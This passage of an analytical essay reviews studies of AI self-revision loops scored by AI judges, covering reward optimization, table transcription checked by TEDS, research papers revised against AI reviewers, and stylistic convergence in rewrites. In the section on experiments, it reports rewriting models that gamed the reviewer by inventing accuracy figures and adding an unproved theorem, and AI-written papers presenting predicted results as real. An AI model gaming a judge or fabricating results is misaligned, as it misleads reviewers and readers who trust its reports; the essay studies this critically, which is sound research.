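More training data raises the peak, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with up to 8,192 answers to choose from, treating a 70-billion-weight model's scores as the true ones. The peak gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used in training. By that rule, ignoring constants, 500 times as many comparisons (300,000 instead of 600) would raise the peak by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted the main results almost as well. Neither experiment included human ratings,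 so both measured how far one model's scores drifted from another's.

A ten-round loop chooses among only 11 versions, so any fall in quality is more likely to come from the revisions than from choosing among them. The formula for the letters assumes that the average draft is as good as the first, but revising can make a text worse on average. In Hu and Tang's detailed runs, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first generation were improvements, depending on the model and task.

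Hu and Tang show that if every rewrite does the same harm, keeping a rewrite only when it scores higher slows the decline but does not stop it. Suppose each rewrite lowers quality by 0.5 points, and the measured difference between two versions has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the judge scores both versions afresh each time, the rewrite scores higher by chance in about 31% of rounds. Quality then falls by about 0.15 points per round on average, even though every accepted rewrite scored higher than the version it replaced.

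### A judge with a veto

Some researchers present selection as a fix for bad revisions. In *Refine-n-Judge*, Cayir, Tao and colleagues (2025) had one model, such as Llama 3.3-70B, criticise an answer, rewrite it and then compare the two versions. If the model preferred the new version, it repeated the process on that version, for up to ten rounds. If not, the process stopped and the old version was kept. They claim that each accepted version is demonstrably better than the one before.

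Most of the evidence comes from GPT-4's judgments. When GPT-4 compared this loop's results with those of a loop that accepted every revision, it preferred this loop's in up to 72.5% of cases after many rounds. It also preferred them to the best of ten separate answers 98.4% of the time. The test is only partly circular, because GPT-4 neither wrote the answers nor made the choices in the loop. But if GPT-4 and Llama share a bias, such as one toward polished style, answers that fit it would count as improvements both in the loop and in GPT-4's comparisons. Cayir and colleagues report no human ratings.

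They also report that the fifth revision beat the original answer in every comparison. Only answers that had already won five comparisons could reach that stage, so the figure doesn't cover the many answers for which the loop stopped earlier. Most of the 78,000 answers in their largest data set had only one or two revisions.

One test did have an exact check. The model had to find the acronym for a title, and its accuracy was 74.8% with a single answer and 81.2% with the loop. This improvement is real, but showing that the veto caused it would require the accuracy of the same loop without a veto.

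Cayir and colleagues then repeated the judge's comparisons ten times with the answers in random order. For the first revision, the judge always agreed with its original decision. Agreement fell to 80% within the first four revisions. When the judge compared the last accepted version with the rejected one that ended the loop, agreement was close to 50%, about the level of chance. The veto therefore seems reliable when the first revision makes a large difference, but much less so when the versions are close.

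The loop was meant to produce training data, so the researchers also trained separate models on the original and revised answers and had four language models compare the results. GPT-4 preferred the model trained on revised answers in 61.6% of cases for the smaller Llama model and 68.5% for the larger one, although the paper's abstract reports more than 74%. The highest win rates, 69.3% and 72.1%, came from Llama 3.3-70B, the paper's example of a model that both revises and judges. Self-preference may explain this, but Claude's figure for the larger model was almost as high, at 70.9%.

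## Tables transcribed from images and checked against the truth

Many of the experiments so far relied on human readers or another model's scores to tell whether a revision had helped. Transcribing a table from an image allows a stricter test, because a program can compare every version with the correct table. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, ran a revision loop on this task. The transcriptions got slightly worse on one set of tables and stayed about the same on another, and the judge missed much of the damage. Removing the judge's comments did not reduce the average decline, so rewriting can apparently do harm even without a judge's feedback.

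### Comparing two tables as trees

The model had to turn a picture of a table into HTML, the code that tells a web browser how to lay out a page. An HTML table has the form of a tree, in which the table branches into rows and the rows branch into cells. *Image-based table recognition* (2019) introduced a measure for comparing two such trees, called tree-edit-distance-based similarity (TEDS). A program finds the cheapest set of edits that turns one tree into the other and calculates

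$$\text{TEDS} = 1 - \frac{d}{\max(|T_1|, |T_2|)}$$

where $d$ is the total cost of the edits and $|T|$ is the number of nodes in a tree. Adding or removing a node costs 1, and so does changing how many columns a cell spans. A change to the text in a cell costs between 0 and 1, depending on how much of the text differs. Identical tables score 1.

An invented balance sheet has four rows and three columns. One row contains the label "Current assets" followed by two empty cells. The tree has $1+1+4+12=18$ nodes, including the table and its body. A transcription that merges the label's row into one wide cell removes two cells and widens a third, so the edit distance $d$ is 3 and TEDS is $1-3/18=0.83$. A transcription that turns 1.12 into 112 loses one character out of four, so $d$ is 0.25 and TEDS is 0.99. The second transcription scores higher, although its mistake is much worse for anyone who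 needs the figures.

TEDS is therefore repeatable, but only a rough guide to what readers care about. In Horn and Keuper (2026), *Beyond String Matching*, three people rated how well 518 transcriptions preserved the original tables. Their average ratings correlated at 0.68 with TEDS and at 0.93 with the scores of a language-model judge that could see the correct table. The 0.93 may be somewhat too high, because the raters' screens highlighted possible differences that a language model had found.

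### Eight versions of each table

Kim used 476 tables from FinTabNet, a collection drawn from the annual reports of large US companies, and 272 from OmniDocBench, which covers academic papers, textbooks, newspapers and handwritten notes. The FinTabNet sample deliberately included many large tables and tables with merged cells.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a lightweight Google model, was both generator and judge. It transcribed each table once from the image alone and then revised the result seven times. In each round, the judge received the image and the latest version, listed up to five errors and gave a score from 0 to 100. The generator received the image, the latest version and the list of errors, but not the score. If the judge found no errors, the generator got a general instruction to improve the transcription.

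Neither role had access to the correct table or to earlier rounds. Like the fresh judge in the essay experiment, this judge saw no old drafts or comments, so they cannot explain its mistakes.

On FinTabNet, average TEDS fell from 0.792 to 0.772, and 44% of that drop came in the first rewrite. By the end, 41.6% of the tables were worse than at the start and 23.9% were better. On OmniDocBench, the average rose by 0.002, which is indistinguishable from no change, but 25.7% of the tables got worse and 20.6% got better. Severe losses, of more than 0.10, affected 11.8% of FinTabNet tables and 4.4% of OmniDocBench tables.

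### High scores for damaged tables

Kim does not report the judge's average score for each round, so readers cannot calculate score inflation from the published results. Other figures suggest that the scores had little room to rise. About 80% of the judge's scores on FinTabNet and 79% on OmniDocBench were 95 or higher, and some broken tables kept a perfect 100. When two versions of a table differed, the judge gave them the same score in 49.1% of cases on FinTabNet and 37.5% on OmniDocBench. When their TEDS differed by at least 0.05, the figures were still 42.2% and 23.6%.

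This looks more like undetected damage than score inflation. If the judge's scores stay level while TEDS drops, the formula for inflation gives a positive number even though the scores have not risen. In the essay and translation experiments, the scores did rise, but human readers could not find the improvement. Some individual tables may still have had inflated scores. When rounds in which either number stayed the same are excluded, the rate of false improvements, where the judge's score rose as TEDS fell, was 20.0% on FinTabNet and 30.7% on OmniDocBench.

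The scores were also noisy. The judge scored 312 versions three times each, at the setting that should give the least randomness, and gave the same score all three times for only 68.6% of them. Scores for the same version differed by up to 25 points.

Using the same model as generator and judge does not seem to be the main reason for these failures. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Opus 4.6 also scored some of the stored versions, and none of their scores correlated positively with TEDS. The two GPT models gave tied scores much less often than Gemini, so finer scoring alone did not solve the problem. But these tests used only 75 to 143 tables and could have missed a weak correlation.

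Horn and Keuper's judge did well on a similar task, using much the same test as Kim's prompt: whether a reader with only the transcription could reconstruct the whole table. Two differences may explain why it did so well. Kim stresses that the judge in the loop has no correct table to compare with and must rely on its own idea of good HTML. Horn and Keuper also pooled different tables transcribed by 21 systems, and Landesberg's judges did better across prompts than within a single prompt.

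### Choosing among the versions

For many tables, at least one later version was better than the first. Kim therefore went back to the finished runs and applied several rules for choosing a version. The table shows the average change in TEDS from the first version.

| Version kept | FinTabNet | OmniDocBench |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 |
| Last | −0.0200 | +0.0020 |
| Random | −0.0143 | +0.0026 |
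| Highest-scored, earliest if tied | −0.0062 | +0.0072 |
| Highest-scored, latest if tied | −0.0179 | +0.0052 |
| New version only if it scores at least 20 points higher | −0.0020 | +0.0116 |
| Best by TEDS | +0.0186 | +0.0260 |

The rule in the last row requires access to the correct tables. On FinTabNet, no rule based on the judge's scores improved on the first version. Choosing the earliest of the highest-scored versions beat choosing at random, but quality fell over the rounds, so favouring early versions would help even if the scores were uninformative. Kim found that randomly shuffled scores with the same pattern of ties could plausibly have done as well.

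The judge was more useful on OmniDocBench. With a required gain of 20 points, later versions replaced 27 of the 272 tables and improved them by about 0.12 on average. Perhaps a rise that large usually means a later version has repaired a badly failed transcription, which is easier to recognise than a misplaced cell. But Kim chose this threshold after seeing the results. On FinTabNet, the same threshold replaced only 12 tables, and the average loss was small enough to be due to chance. Thresholds of 60 or more replaced none.

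Asking the judge to compare two versions directly did not help either. Its choice had the higher TEDS in 48.4% of comparisons on FinTabNet and 49.1% on OmniDocBench, about the same as chance.

### How a section label became a header

One FinTabNet table has a section label like "Current assets" in the invented balance sheet. Gemini's first version put the label in an ordinary cell in the first column, as in the correct table. Gemini, acting as judge, listed this as an error that obscured the table's hierarchy. Gemini, acting as generator, then merged the row into a single full-width header in response. This was the only change, and TEDS fell. Kim found the same sequence in a table from OmniDocBench.

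The generator and judge shared a tendency, as Pan and colleagues had suggested for the essays. Both favored a wide header for section labels, while the people who prepared the reference had used separate cells. A reader would probably understand either version, but a program that requires three cells in every row might not handle the wide header. Kim collected no human ratings, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of the drop in TEDS a reader would notice. Scores on a version of TEDS that ignores the text also fell in these examples, which Kim takes as evidence of structural damage. But that version uses the same reference, so a lower score doesn't establish that the reference's layout is better.

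To see how common such conflicts were, Kim had a language model check 48 of the judge's comments against the correct tables. It classified 28 as contradicting the correct table and 12 as identifying real errors. For the tables with the largest losses, 12 of 13 comments contradicted the correct table. The generator acted on 16 of the contradicting comments, and TEDS fell after 13 of them. TEDS rose after 11 of the 12 comments that identified real errors.

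Kim also classified the 48 comments by hand, without seeing the model's labels, and agreed with the model on 39. By Kim's labels, TEDS fell after 13 of 20 contradictory comments, a weaker pattern. Most of the contradictions concerned layout conventions, and only 4 of 34 described something that was not in the image. The judge therefore erred mostly by applying different conventions for a correct HTML table, and seldom by misreading the image.

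### Rewriting without the judge's comments

A control run does not support blaming the judge's comments for the whole decline. Kim repeated the loop without the comments, giving the generator only its previous version, the image and a general request to improve the transcription. On the 99 FinTabNet tables for which both runs finished, the average loss was 0.0122 both with and without the comments.

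The generator changed its transcription in 45.9% of rounds with the comments and 16.3% without them. The comments improved the final version of 35 tables and worsened that of 30, and these effects almost cancelled out. In each run, about 43% of the changes lowered TEDS.

Kim then tested whether a different instruction could prevent the damage. Two runs started from the same first versions of all the tables. In one, Kim again asked the generator only for improvement. In the other, Kim told it to keep the previous HTML unless the image clearly showed a mistake, and not to change rows, columns or merged cells needlessly. Neither run included comments from the judge.

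On FinTabNet, the instruction to preserve structure cut severe losses from 17 tables (3.6%) to 4 (0.8%), a difference that chance would rarely produce. On OmniDocBench, they fell from 6 tables to 2, which could easily be chance. The instruction did not raise average quality. When Kim kept the judge's comments, it also gave no clear protection on the 99 FinTabNet tables, where severe losses were 11.1% without it and 12.1% with it. When a generator is told to preserve the structure and also told that the structure is wrong, it seems to follow the second message often enough to cancel the benefit.

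The average loss is less certain than the severe losses. When Kim repeated unconstrained rewriting on the smaller sample, the average loss of 0.0122 did not recur, and two later runs averaged almost exactly zero. In the larger run, with all 476 tables, the loss was only 0.003. Kim suspects the requests may have reached different servers running the same model, but could not confirm this. The comparison between the two instructions is more reliable because both runs started from identical tables.

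Repeated editing can damage other documents too. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) attributes 70–73% of the damage by GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano to deleted content, but 22–27% of the damage by Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Claude models, which are newer, mostly left the content in place but altered it incorrectly. A check for missing text would miss most of this damage, as it would miss the label that became a header.

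Kim recommends a program that detects changes in the number of rows, columns and merged cells. In the 99-table run with comments, 23 of the 27 severe drops from one version to the next involved a structural change. Kim did not test such a program inside the loop, and it would need a way to allow structural changes that correct mistakes.

### Which generators gained from the loop

Revising a transcription that is already good can improve it only a little but can make it much worse. To test how far this explains the results, Kim ran the loop with five other generators on 100 FinTabNet tables, keeping Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite as the judge. The third column shows the room for improvement, which is the TEDS of the best of the eight versions minus the TEDS of the first.

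| Generator | First version | Room for improvement | Change by the last version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.568 | 0.128 | +0.092 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.717 | 0.051 | +0.002 |
| MiniMax M3 | 0.776 | 0.047 | −0.015 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.783 | 0.022 | −0.010 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.788 | 0.027 | −0.012 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.856 | 0.018 | −0.064 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the worst first versions and gained far more than any other model. Choosing among its versions by the judge's scores also beat choosing at random, however Kim broke the ties. Kimi K2.6 had the best first versions and lost the most. Across the six models, the correlation between room for improvement and the loop's effect was 0.77.

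Part of that correlation is built into the measurement, because the best version can never be worse than the last one, so a loop that improves the tables automatically increases the measured room for improvement. The quality of the first version is a fairer predictor, and the extremes show the same pattern. The effect of the comments in the 99-table control also fits this pattern. They raised TEDS by 0.030 for the quarter of the tables with the worst first versions and lowered it by 0.020 for the quarter with the best.

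The results could also be explained by the difference in ability between the judge and each generator, which Kim's design cannot rule out. Gemini transcribed tables much better than Claude Haiku 4.5 and somewhat worse than Kimi K2.6. If models that transcribe better also judge better, Haiku received advice from a stronger model and Kimi from a weaker one. Separating the two explanations would require testing each generator with several judges of different ability.

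Kim also set Gemini to a low level of reasoning. In RefineBench, Lee and colleagues found that the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B gained 1.4 points from refining its own answers, while the version without reasoning lost 1.6. More reasoning might therefore have reversed an effect as small as the one on FinTabNet.

Revision has worked better on tables chosen because they were difficult for several models. Xiao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Correction*, built a system that turns the HTML back into a picture and compares it with the original image. One model decides whether a table needs more work, and another accepts a new version only if its picture matches the original better by a set margin. Neither has access to the correct table. Across three table-reading models, average TEDS rose by about 0.016.

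Better checking explains only part of that gain. The largest improvement, nearly 0.057, was on large tables, which the system can split into smaller pieces before reading them. Qwen3.5-397B, the general model that controls the process, also read large tables well. It scored 0.923 on them by itself, compared with 0.867 for the specialised reader MinerU2.5-Pro alone and 0.927 for MinerU2.5-Pro with the whole system. Much of the improvement on those tables may therefore come from the splitting and from Qwen's contribution.

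## Research papers revised against AI reviewers

A program can check a transcribed table against the correct one, but there is no correct version of a research paper to check against. A paper's quality depends on whether its findings are true, new and important, and whether readers can follow it. An AI reviewer acting as judge usually combines all of these in one score, so a higher score after revision could mean better science, clearer writing or neither.

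Four studies had AI models revise papers submitted to AI conferences, mainly the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu et al., 2025) had a model rewrite low-scoring papers by following AI reviews. *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) allowed changes only to a paper's presentation and kept the highest-scoring version. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei et al., 2026) had a model rewrite each paper once. *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma et al., 2026) also let the model change the code and run new experiments.

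| Study | What the revision could change | AI reviewer's score | Check from outside the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Text | 5.79 to 6.09 (AI-written papers), 5.66 to 6.02 (human-written) | Co-authors judged individual fixes |
| Zhao and colleagues | Presentation only | Up 3.33 (borderline papers) | Blind comparison by human readers |
| Baumann and colleagues | Text, in one pass | Up 0.45 on average | The researchers inspected five rewrites |
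| Vats and colleagues | Text, code and experiments | 5.37 to 6.53 (best version) | A second AI reviewer |

The scores come from different reviewers and scales, so the sizes of the gains are not directly comparable.

### Gains that come from choosing papers or versions

Li and colleagues collected 100 human-written ICLR papers and had DeepSeek models write another 100 on the same topics. A reviewer system running on DeepSeek-R1 scored them all. If a paper averaged below 6 out of 10, another DeepSeek model revised it and the reviewer scored it again, up to five times. The gains in the table are for the first revision, which covered 22 AI-written papers and 35 human-written ones. By the third round of reviews, after two revisions, every AI-written paper had reached 6, but 5% of the human-written papers never did.

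Some of this rise would probably have happened without any revision, because of regression to the mean. A paper that scores below 6 has probably scored a little low by chance, so its next score will tend to be higher even if the text stays the same. Scoring the unrevised papers a second time would have measured this effect, but the study reports no such control.

Their results do allow a rough estimate. Three other models scored the AI-written papers before and after the first revision. These models had played no part in choosing the papers, so bad luck should have affected their first scores much less. The average score rose by 0.10 with GPT-4o and 0.19 with Qwen3, and stayed at 6.10 with a small Gemini model. The mean of those three changes is about a third of DeepSeek's 0.30 increase. The rest of DeepSeek's increase may be a rebound from unlucky first scores, or the revisions may have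 matched what DeepSeek in particular scores highly.

The rule for accepting papers makes the later rounds even harder to interpret. A paper left the loop the first time it reached 6, and nobody scored it again, so a paper whose true score was 5.8 needed only one lucky review in up to six attempts. The papers that never reached 6 are skewed the other way, because they are by definition the ones whose scores stayed low. DeepSeek's average for them rose only from 5.49 to 5.61 over five revisions, and the other three models' averages fell slightly.

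Li and colleagues argue that AI reviewers undervalue such papers, many of which discuss risks, bias or other problems. As evidence, they note that ICLR's human reviewers considered the papers valuable and that the conference accepted one. However, those reviewers scored the papers only about 5 out of 10, no higher than DeepSeek did.

Selection also affects the main result in *AppliedScientist*. Vats and colleagues revised 30 ICLR papers, 25 of them rejected and 5 narrowly accepted, for five rounds each. Their gain of 1.16 points compares each original with its highest-scoring revision. They also publish the scores from every round for ten randomly chosen papers, which have these averages:

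| Original | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Each paper's best revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 6.6 |

For these ten papers, the gain is 1.3 points with the best revision but only 0.5 with the last. One paper started at 7, and its revisions scored 5, 5, 7, 4 and 7. Choosing the best revision is reasonable because an author can submit it instead of the last, but some of those revisions scored highest by luck. Scoring each of them a second time would have shown how many.

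The outside check has the same weakness. It used Stanford Reviewer, a separate AI system whose comments the revising model never saw. Stanford Reviewer's average score rose from 5.50 to 6.15, but this increase also compares each original with its best revision, apparently the one Stanford Reviewer itself scored highest. The 0.65-point gain would be much stronger evidence if the first reviewer had chosen the revision and Stanford Reviewer had then scored it.

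One chart in *AppliedScientist* starts each curve with the human reviewers' average score for the original paper and continues it with the AI reviewer's scores for the revisions. On the ten papers with published scores, the human reviewers averaged 3.9 and the AI reviewer 5.3 for the same unrevised text, so the curves would rise by more than a point on average even if the model changed nothing. The overall gain of 1.16 doesn't have this problem because the scores before and after revision both come from the AI reviewer.

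Baumann and colleagues provide the cleanest measurement of a rise in scores, because they chose 60 ICLR 2026 papers at random and counted every rewrite, not only the best. GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4 rewrote each paper after receiving its AI review. The two rewriting models, four versions of the instructions and three reviewer models made 24 conditions, across which scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10. With every reviewer model, more papers' scores rose than fell.

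The two GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The researchers see this as consistent with self-preference, but only GPT models did the rewriting, and the GPT reviewers may respond more strongly to any rewriting, whichever model does it. Testing the reviewers on papers rewritten by Claude would help distinguish the two explanations. The experiment also doesn't show whether scores would keep rising over further rounds, because each paper was rewritten only once.

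### What human readers thought of the revisions

Only Zhao and colleagues asked people to compare whole papers before and after revision. Their system first searches for a rubric. A model proposes criteria, an AI reviewer scores papers on each one, and a statistical model uses those scores to predict how many citations each paper will get in its first year. The system keeps the rubric that leads to the most accurate predictions and tries to improve it.

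A second search then uses the rubric to revise a paper. In each of up to 120 steps, a model proposes edits to particular passages and the reviewer scores the result. The next step starts from the highest-scoring version so far. The model's instructions forbid changes to the experimental results, and the software blocks edits to tables.

With OpenAI's o3 model, the average rubric score rose by 3.33 points for borderline papers, 2.98 for clear rejects and 1.67 for clear accepts. Without the search, borderline papers gained only 1.46 points. The search gives the model more chances both to improve a paper and to produce a version that the reviewer overrates.

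In the human test, researchers and engineers who had or were pursuing relevant PhDs compared 364 pairs of papers, each an original and its revision, without knowing which was which. Three people assessed each pair, and a majority preferred the revision in 287 pairs (79%). Revisions received 74% of individual votes. This is good evidence that people who read such papers found the revisions better.

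The readers picked the better version but did not score either, so their votes don't show how much of the reviewer's three-point gain was inflation. The rubric suggests that some of it was undeserved. The published example, which o1 produced, has 61 items, and only six are about writing and presentation. Raising all six from 0 to 10 would lift the average by just under one point, so better writing and presentation scores alone could not account for a three-point gain under that rubric.

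Better presentation can also raise the marks for items such as the explanation of the problem or the discussion of limitations. But if rewriting can legitimately improve 30 of the 61 items, each of those 30 would have to rise by almost 7 points out of 10 to raise the overall average by 3.33 points. If o3's rubric was similar, it seems more likely that the reviewer also raised its marks for things that rewriting cannot change, such as the quality of the data or the choice of methods for comparison. Zhao and colleagues could check this by publishing the gain for each item.

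The rubric successfully predicted citations for papers that nobody had revised to score well on it, but it may not do so for revised papers. The revision loop also maximises the plain average of the rubric's items rather than the predicted number of citations. It will take time to learn whether the revised papers receive more citations.

Li and colleagues used human judgement in two narrower ways. First, they chose the 15 pairs of papers in which the AI reviewer most strongly favoured the AI-written paper over a human-written one on the same topic. Two people assessed each pair without knowing who had written which paper. They preferred the human-written paper in 17 of the 30 assessments and the AI-written one in 10, with 3 ties. The human-written papers did better even though the researchers had removed their figures and appendices to hide their origin. A split of 17 to 10 could be chance,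 but it doesn't support the AI reviewer's preference. The check also doesn't test revision, since both papers in each pair were first versions.

The second check did examine revisions, but passage by passage rather than as whole papers. The AI reviewers raised 250 issues with the 22 low-scoring AI-written papers, and raised 133 of them again with the revised versions. For the other 117, two co-authors compared the relevant passages and agreed that 81 had improved. The researchers report this as 81 of 174 issues, or 47%, after excluding 56 that no change to the text could fix. However, excluding 56 from 250 leaves 194 issues, which makes the figure 42%.

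The co-authors knew which passage was the revised one, and they looked only at passages connected to a complaint. They could therefore confirm that a revision had fixed something, but not that it hadn't damaged the rest of the paper. In the table experiment, revisions often damaged correct parts of a transcription.

### Experiments that took place and experiments that did not

Baumann and colleagues read five rewrites that had gained at least one point, but they did not have people score the rewritten papers. Most of the changes in those five were stylistic, such as more confident abstracts and longer lists of contributions. Across all 60 papers, the average rewrite added 52 hedging words such as "may" and removed 29. It added 34 emphatic words such as "robust" and removed 23.

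Some of the other changes were much worse. One rewrite added a section on how the method performed under different settings, with invented accuracy figures. Another added a theorem without a proof. Such papers score higher even though their science is less trustworthy, which meets even the stricter definition of reward hacking. The researchers examined only five papers, and did so themselves, so the results show that this happens but not how often.

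Even before revision, the AI-written papers in *LLM-REVal* reported results that the model had predicted, because running real experiments would have taken too long. The AI reviewer had only the manuscripts, so it could not tell that the results were predictions. It gave these papers an average score of 6.21, compared with 5.94 for the human-written ones. Revision could improve the writing in these papers but not the reliability of their findings.

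*AppliedScientist* is the only one of the four systems that can add real evidence in a revision. The model has the paper's code and a powerful graphics processor, and can repeat experiments, test further methods and analyse the results before it changes the text. Five rounds of revision take about nine hours and cost $65 per paper, while a rewrite in the experiment by Baumann and colleagues costs about 25 cents.

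Vats and colleagues print the AI reviewer's assessment of a revised paper on backdoor attacks, in which an attacker trains an image model to fail whenever a picture contains a certain pattern. The original paper measured how much the output deteriorated when the pattern was present. But the pattern covers 10% of the picture, so even a model that hasn't been attacked does worse. The revised paper separates the two effects, attributing 30.4 percentage points of a 76.4% loss to the covered area and 46.0 to the attack. If the new measurements are correct, this is a scientific improvement and deserves a higher score. The reviewer also found a weakness in the new material: one defence's perfect detection score rested on only 15 test cases.

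The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution (85%), such as missing comparisons or unclear explanations. It resolved only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea itself, such as a lack of novelty, partly because the model had instructions to leave the paper's central contribution alone and record any objection that would require replacing it. Vats and colleagues do not state who decided whether a weakness was resolved. If the AI reviewer in the loop decided, these figures are no more independent than its scores.

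Still, five rounds of rewriting rarely removed the reviewer's objections about novelty. This reviewer can search an index of about a million papers, so it has evidence that does not depend on how well a paper is written. The researchers looked up the 23 papers cited in its remaining objections and found that all of them existed and supported the criticism. Better wording may have less effect on a judge with access to outside evidence, at least on the questions that the evidence covers.

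The reviewer reads the manuscript without checking the code or the records of the runs, so an invented experimental result could receive as much credit as a real one. Scores from Stanford Reviewer don't solve this problem, because it is also a model judging the manuscript. The revision system saves its code and results, so a person could rerun a sample of the new experiments, but Vats and colleagues report no such check.

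Agreement between two AI reviewers is also weaker evidence than it may seem. On the 60 papers in the experiment by Baumann and colleagues, scores from GPT-5.1 and Claude had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with those of individual human reviewers. The correlation between human reviewers was just 0.14. A single human score would therefore be a poor independent measure of a revised paper, and a convincing test would need several human readers for each one.

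*AppliedScientist* includes a control in which the model revises the paper without any reviewer's comments and gets the same general request for self-criticism in every round. Scores rose much less in this condition. But as in the earlier patent experiment, the only reviewer that scored these versions was the one whose comments guided the other revisions. Stanford Reviewer did not score the unguided versions, so nobody knows whether it would also have scored the guided ones higher.

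### Whether clearer writing deserves a higher score

Baumann and colleagues hold that an AI reviewer's score should rise only if the scientific content has improved. They accept that AI can make papers more readable, but object to automatic rewriting, without human oversight, that aims to please the reviewer. However, they included clarity in their reviewers' criteria, so if the rewrites were clearer, part of the 0.45-point gain was justified under those criteria.

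Whether such a gain counts as inflation depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Suppose a revision raises a paper's clarity from 4 to 8 out of 10, leaves its science unchanged and increases the AI reviewer's overall score by 2 points. If the score is meant to measure only the science, all 2 points are inflation. If clarity should make up a fifth of the score, 0.8 points of the increase are justified and the other 1.2 are inflation.

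Li and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of wording, by having a model rephrase human-written papers paragraph by paragraph while preserving the content. With 40% of the text rephrased, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. This is about two thirds of the gain that human-written papers made from a full revision guided by reviews, though the two groups may not be comparable. Some of the rise may again be a rebound, since the papers started below the average for human-written work. But scores increased with the share of text rephrased, and a rebound alone would not produce that pattern. Nobody asked human readers whether the rephrased papers were clearer or just sounded more like AI writing.

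There is a good argument for letting clarity affect the score for science too. A reviewer who cannot tell how the authors chose their examples has reason to doubt the results. An explanation may give the reviewer better grounds for trusting them, even though the research has not changed.

That argument works only if the explanation is true. The authors know how they chose their examples, and the model in *AppliedScientist* can look for the answer in the code. A model that has only the manuscript can rearrange its contents but can only guess at missing details. Many criticisms in reviews are about missing details, so a loop that rewards a model for answering every criticism also rewards it for inventing those details.

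Scoring presentation and soundness separately would make score inflation easier to detect. If a revision changes only the wording, a higher mark for presentation may be fair, but a higher mark for the soundness of the experiments needs a specific justification, such as a previously missing explanation. The reviewer in *AppliedScientist* already gives separate marks for soundness, presentation and contribution. None of the four studies reports how these marks changed across revisions.

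An author who wants a more readable paper before submitting it can benefit from the kind of revision that readers preferred in the *APRES* test, but if a conference uses the score to choose papers, a 25-cent rewrite could move a paper ahead of better research. If every author used the same tool and gained the same amount, the order of the papers would not change, but their writing would probably become more alike. Baumann and colleagues measured the similarity of abstracts and introductions on a scale with a maximum of 1, and the average between papers rose from 0.497 to 0.529 after one rewrite. The exact size of that increase is uncertain because they report 6,903 pairs, while 60 papers can form only 1,770, so the calculation may have included several versions of the same paper.

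## Drafts and personal narratives rewritten toward one style

The research papers grew more alike after one rewrite, and either the generator or the judge could cause this. The generator may have a default style and move every text toward it, even if nobody scores the result (we call this drift). Or the judge may favour features such as length, formatting or polish, and its comments and scores may lead the generator to add them (we call this pull). Either can inflate scores if the judge likes the resulting style more than readers do.

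### One rewrite of 300 personal stories

The clearest evidence of drift comes from *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026), an experiment with no judge. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote 300 true first-person stories, averaging 244 words, from sources such as Reddit posts and oral history transcripts. Each model rewrote every story three times, with separate prompts to improve it while preserving its meaning, to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone, and just to rewrite it. A program then measured 13 markers of style in the 2,700 rewrites.

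When asked simply to improve the stories, all three models shifted each marker in the same direction. On average, a measure of vocabulary diversity rose by 53% and comma frequency by 67%, while contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. GPT-5.4 changed one writer's "I can't stop crying" to "I cannot stop crying".

Van Nuenen reports these shifts as effect sizes, which compare a change with the ordinary variation between texts. The usual formula, known as Cohen's $d$, is

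$$d = \frac{\text{average of rewrites} - \text{average of originals}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Suppose the words in the original stories average 4.00 letters, with a standard deviation of 0.25 between stories, and rewriting raises the average to 4.15 (all invented figures). The effect size is $0.15/0.25 = 0.6$. If average word length is normally distributed across stories, the average rewrite has longer words than about 73% of the originals. With an effect size of 1.45, it would have longer words than about 93%.

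The table shows the mean effect size over the 13 markers, ignoring the direction of each change.

| Model | Improve | Rewrite | Improve, preserving voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 |

(For contractions, first-person pronouns and emotion words, the divisor is the standard deviation of the individual changes, so the means mix two slightly different measures.)

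Removing the word "improve" from the prompt made little difference, which suggests that the models were not just responding to a request for better prose. Asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced the mean effect by about a third. This instruction cut the increases in word length and emotion words by about 55%, but reduced the loss of first-person pronouns by only 10–15%.

Van Nuenen also measured the stories' spread, since the same shift in every story would leave the differences between them unchanged. Claude's rewrites were on average 9% closer to their common centre than the originals had been to theirs. The other two models reduced the spread by less. When instructed to preserve voice, Claude kept more of the stories' original style, but the rewrites became even more similar to each other, with spread falling by 16%.

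The modest drop in spread is better evidence of convergence than the more dramatic-looking results of a matching test, in which a program searched for the original closest in style to each rewrite. It found the right story for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, where guessing would give 0.3%. But the test can fail even if no differences between stories are lost, because if every rewrite shifts by the same amount in the same direction, it may end up closer in style to another story's original than to its own.

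The rewrites were also more predictable than the originals, as measured by perplexity, which is how uncertain a language model is about each next word. With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, average perplexity fell from 22.8 for the originals to 17.7 for GPT-5.4's rewrites, 20.7 for Claude's and 21.8 for Gemini's. GPT-5.4 changed the style markers least but made the text most predictable, so the ranking of the models depends on the measure.

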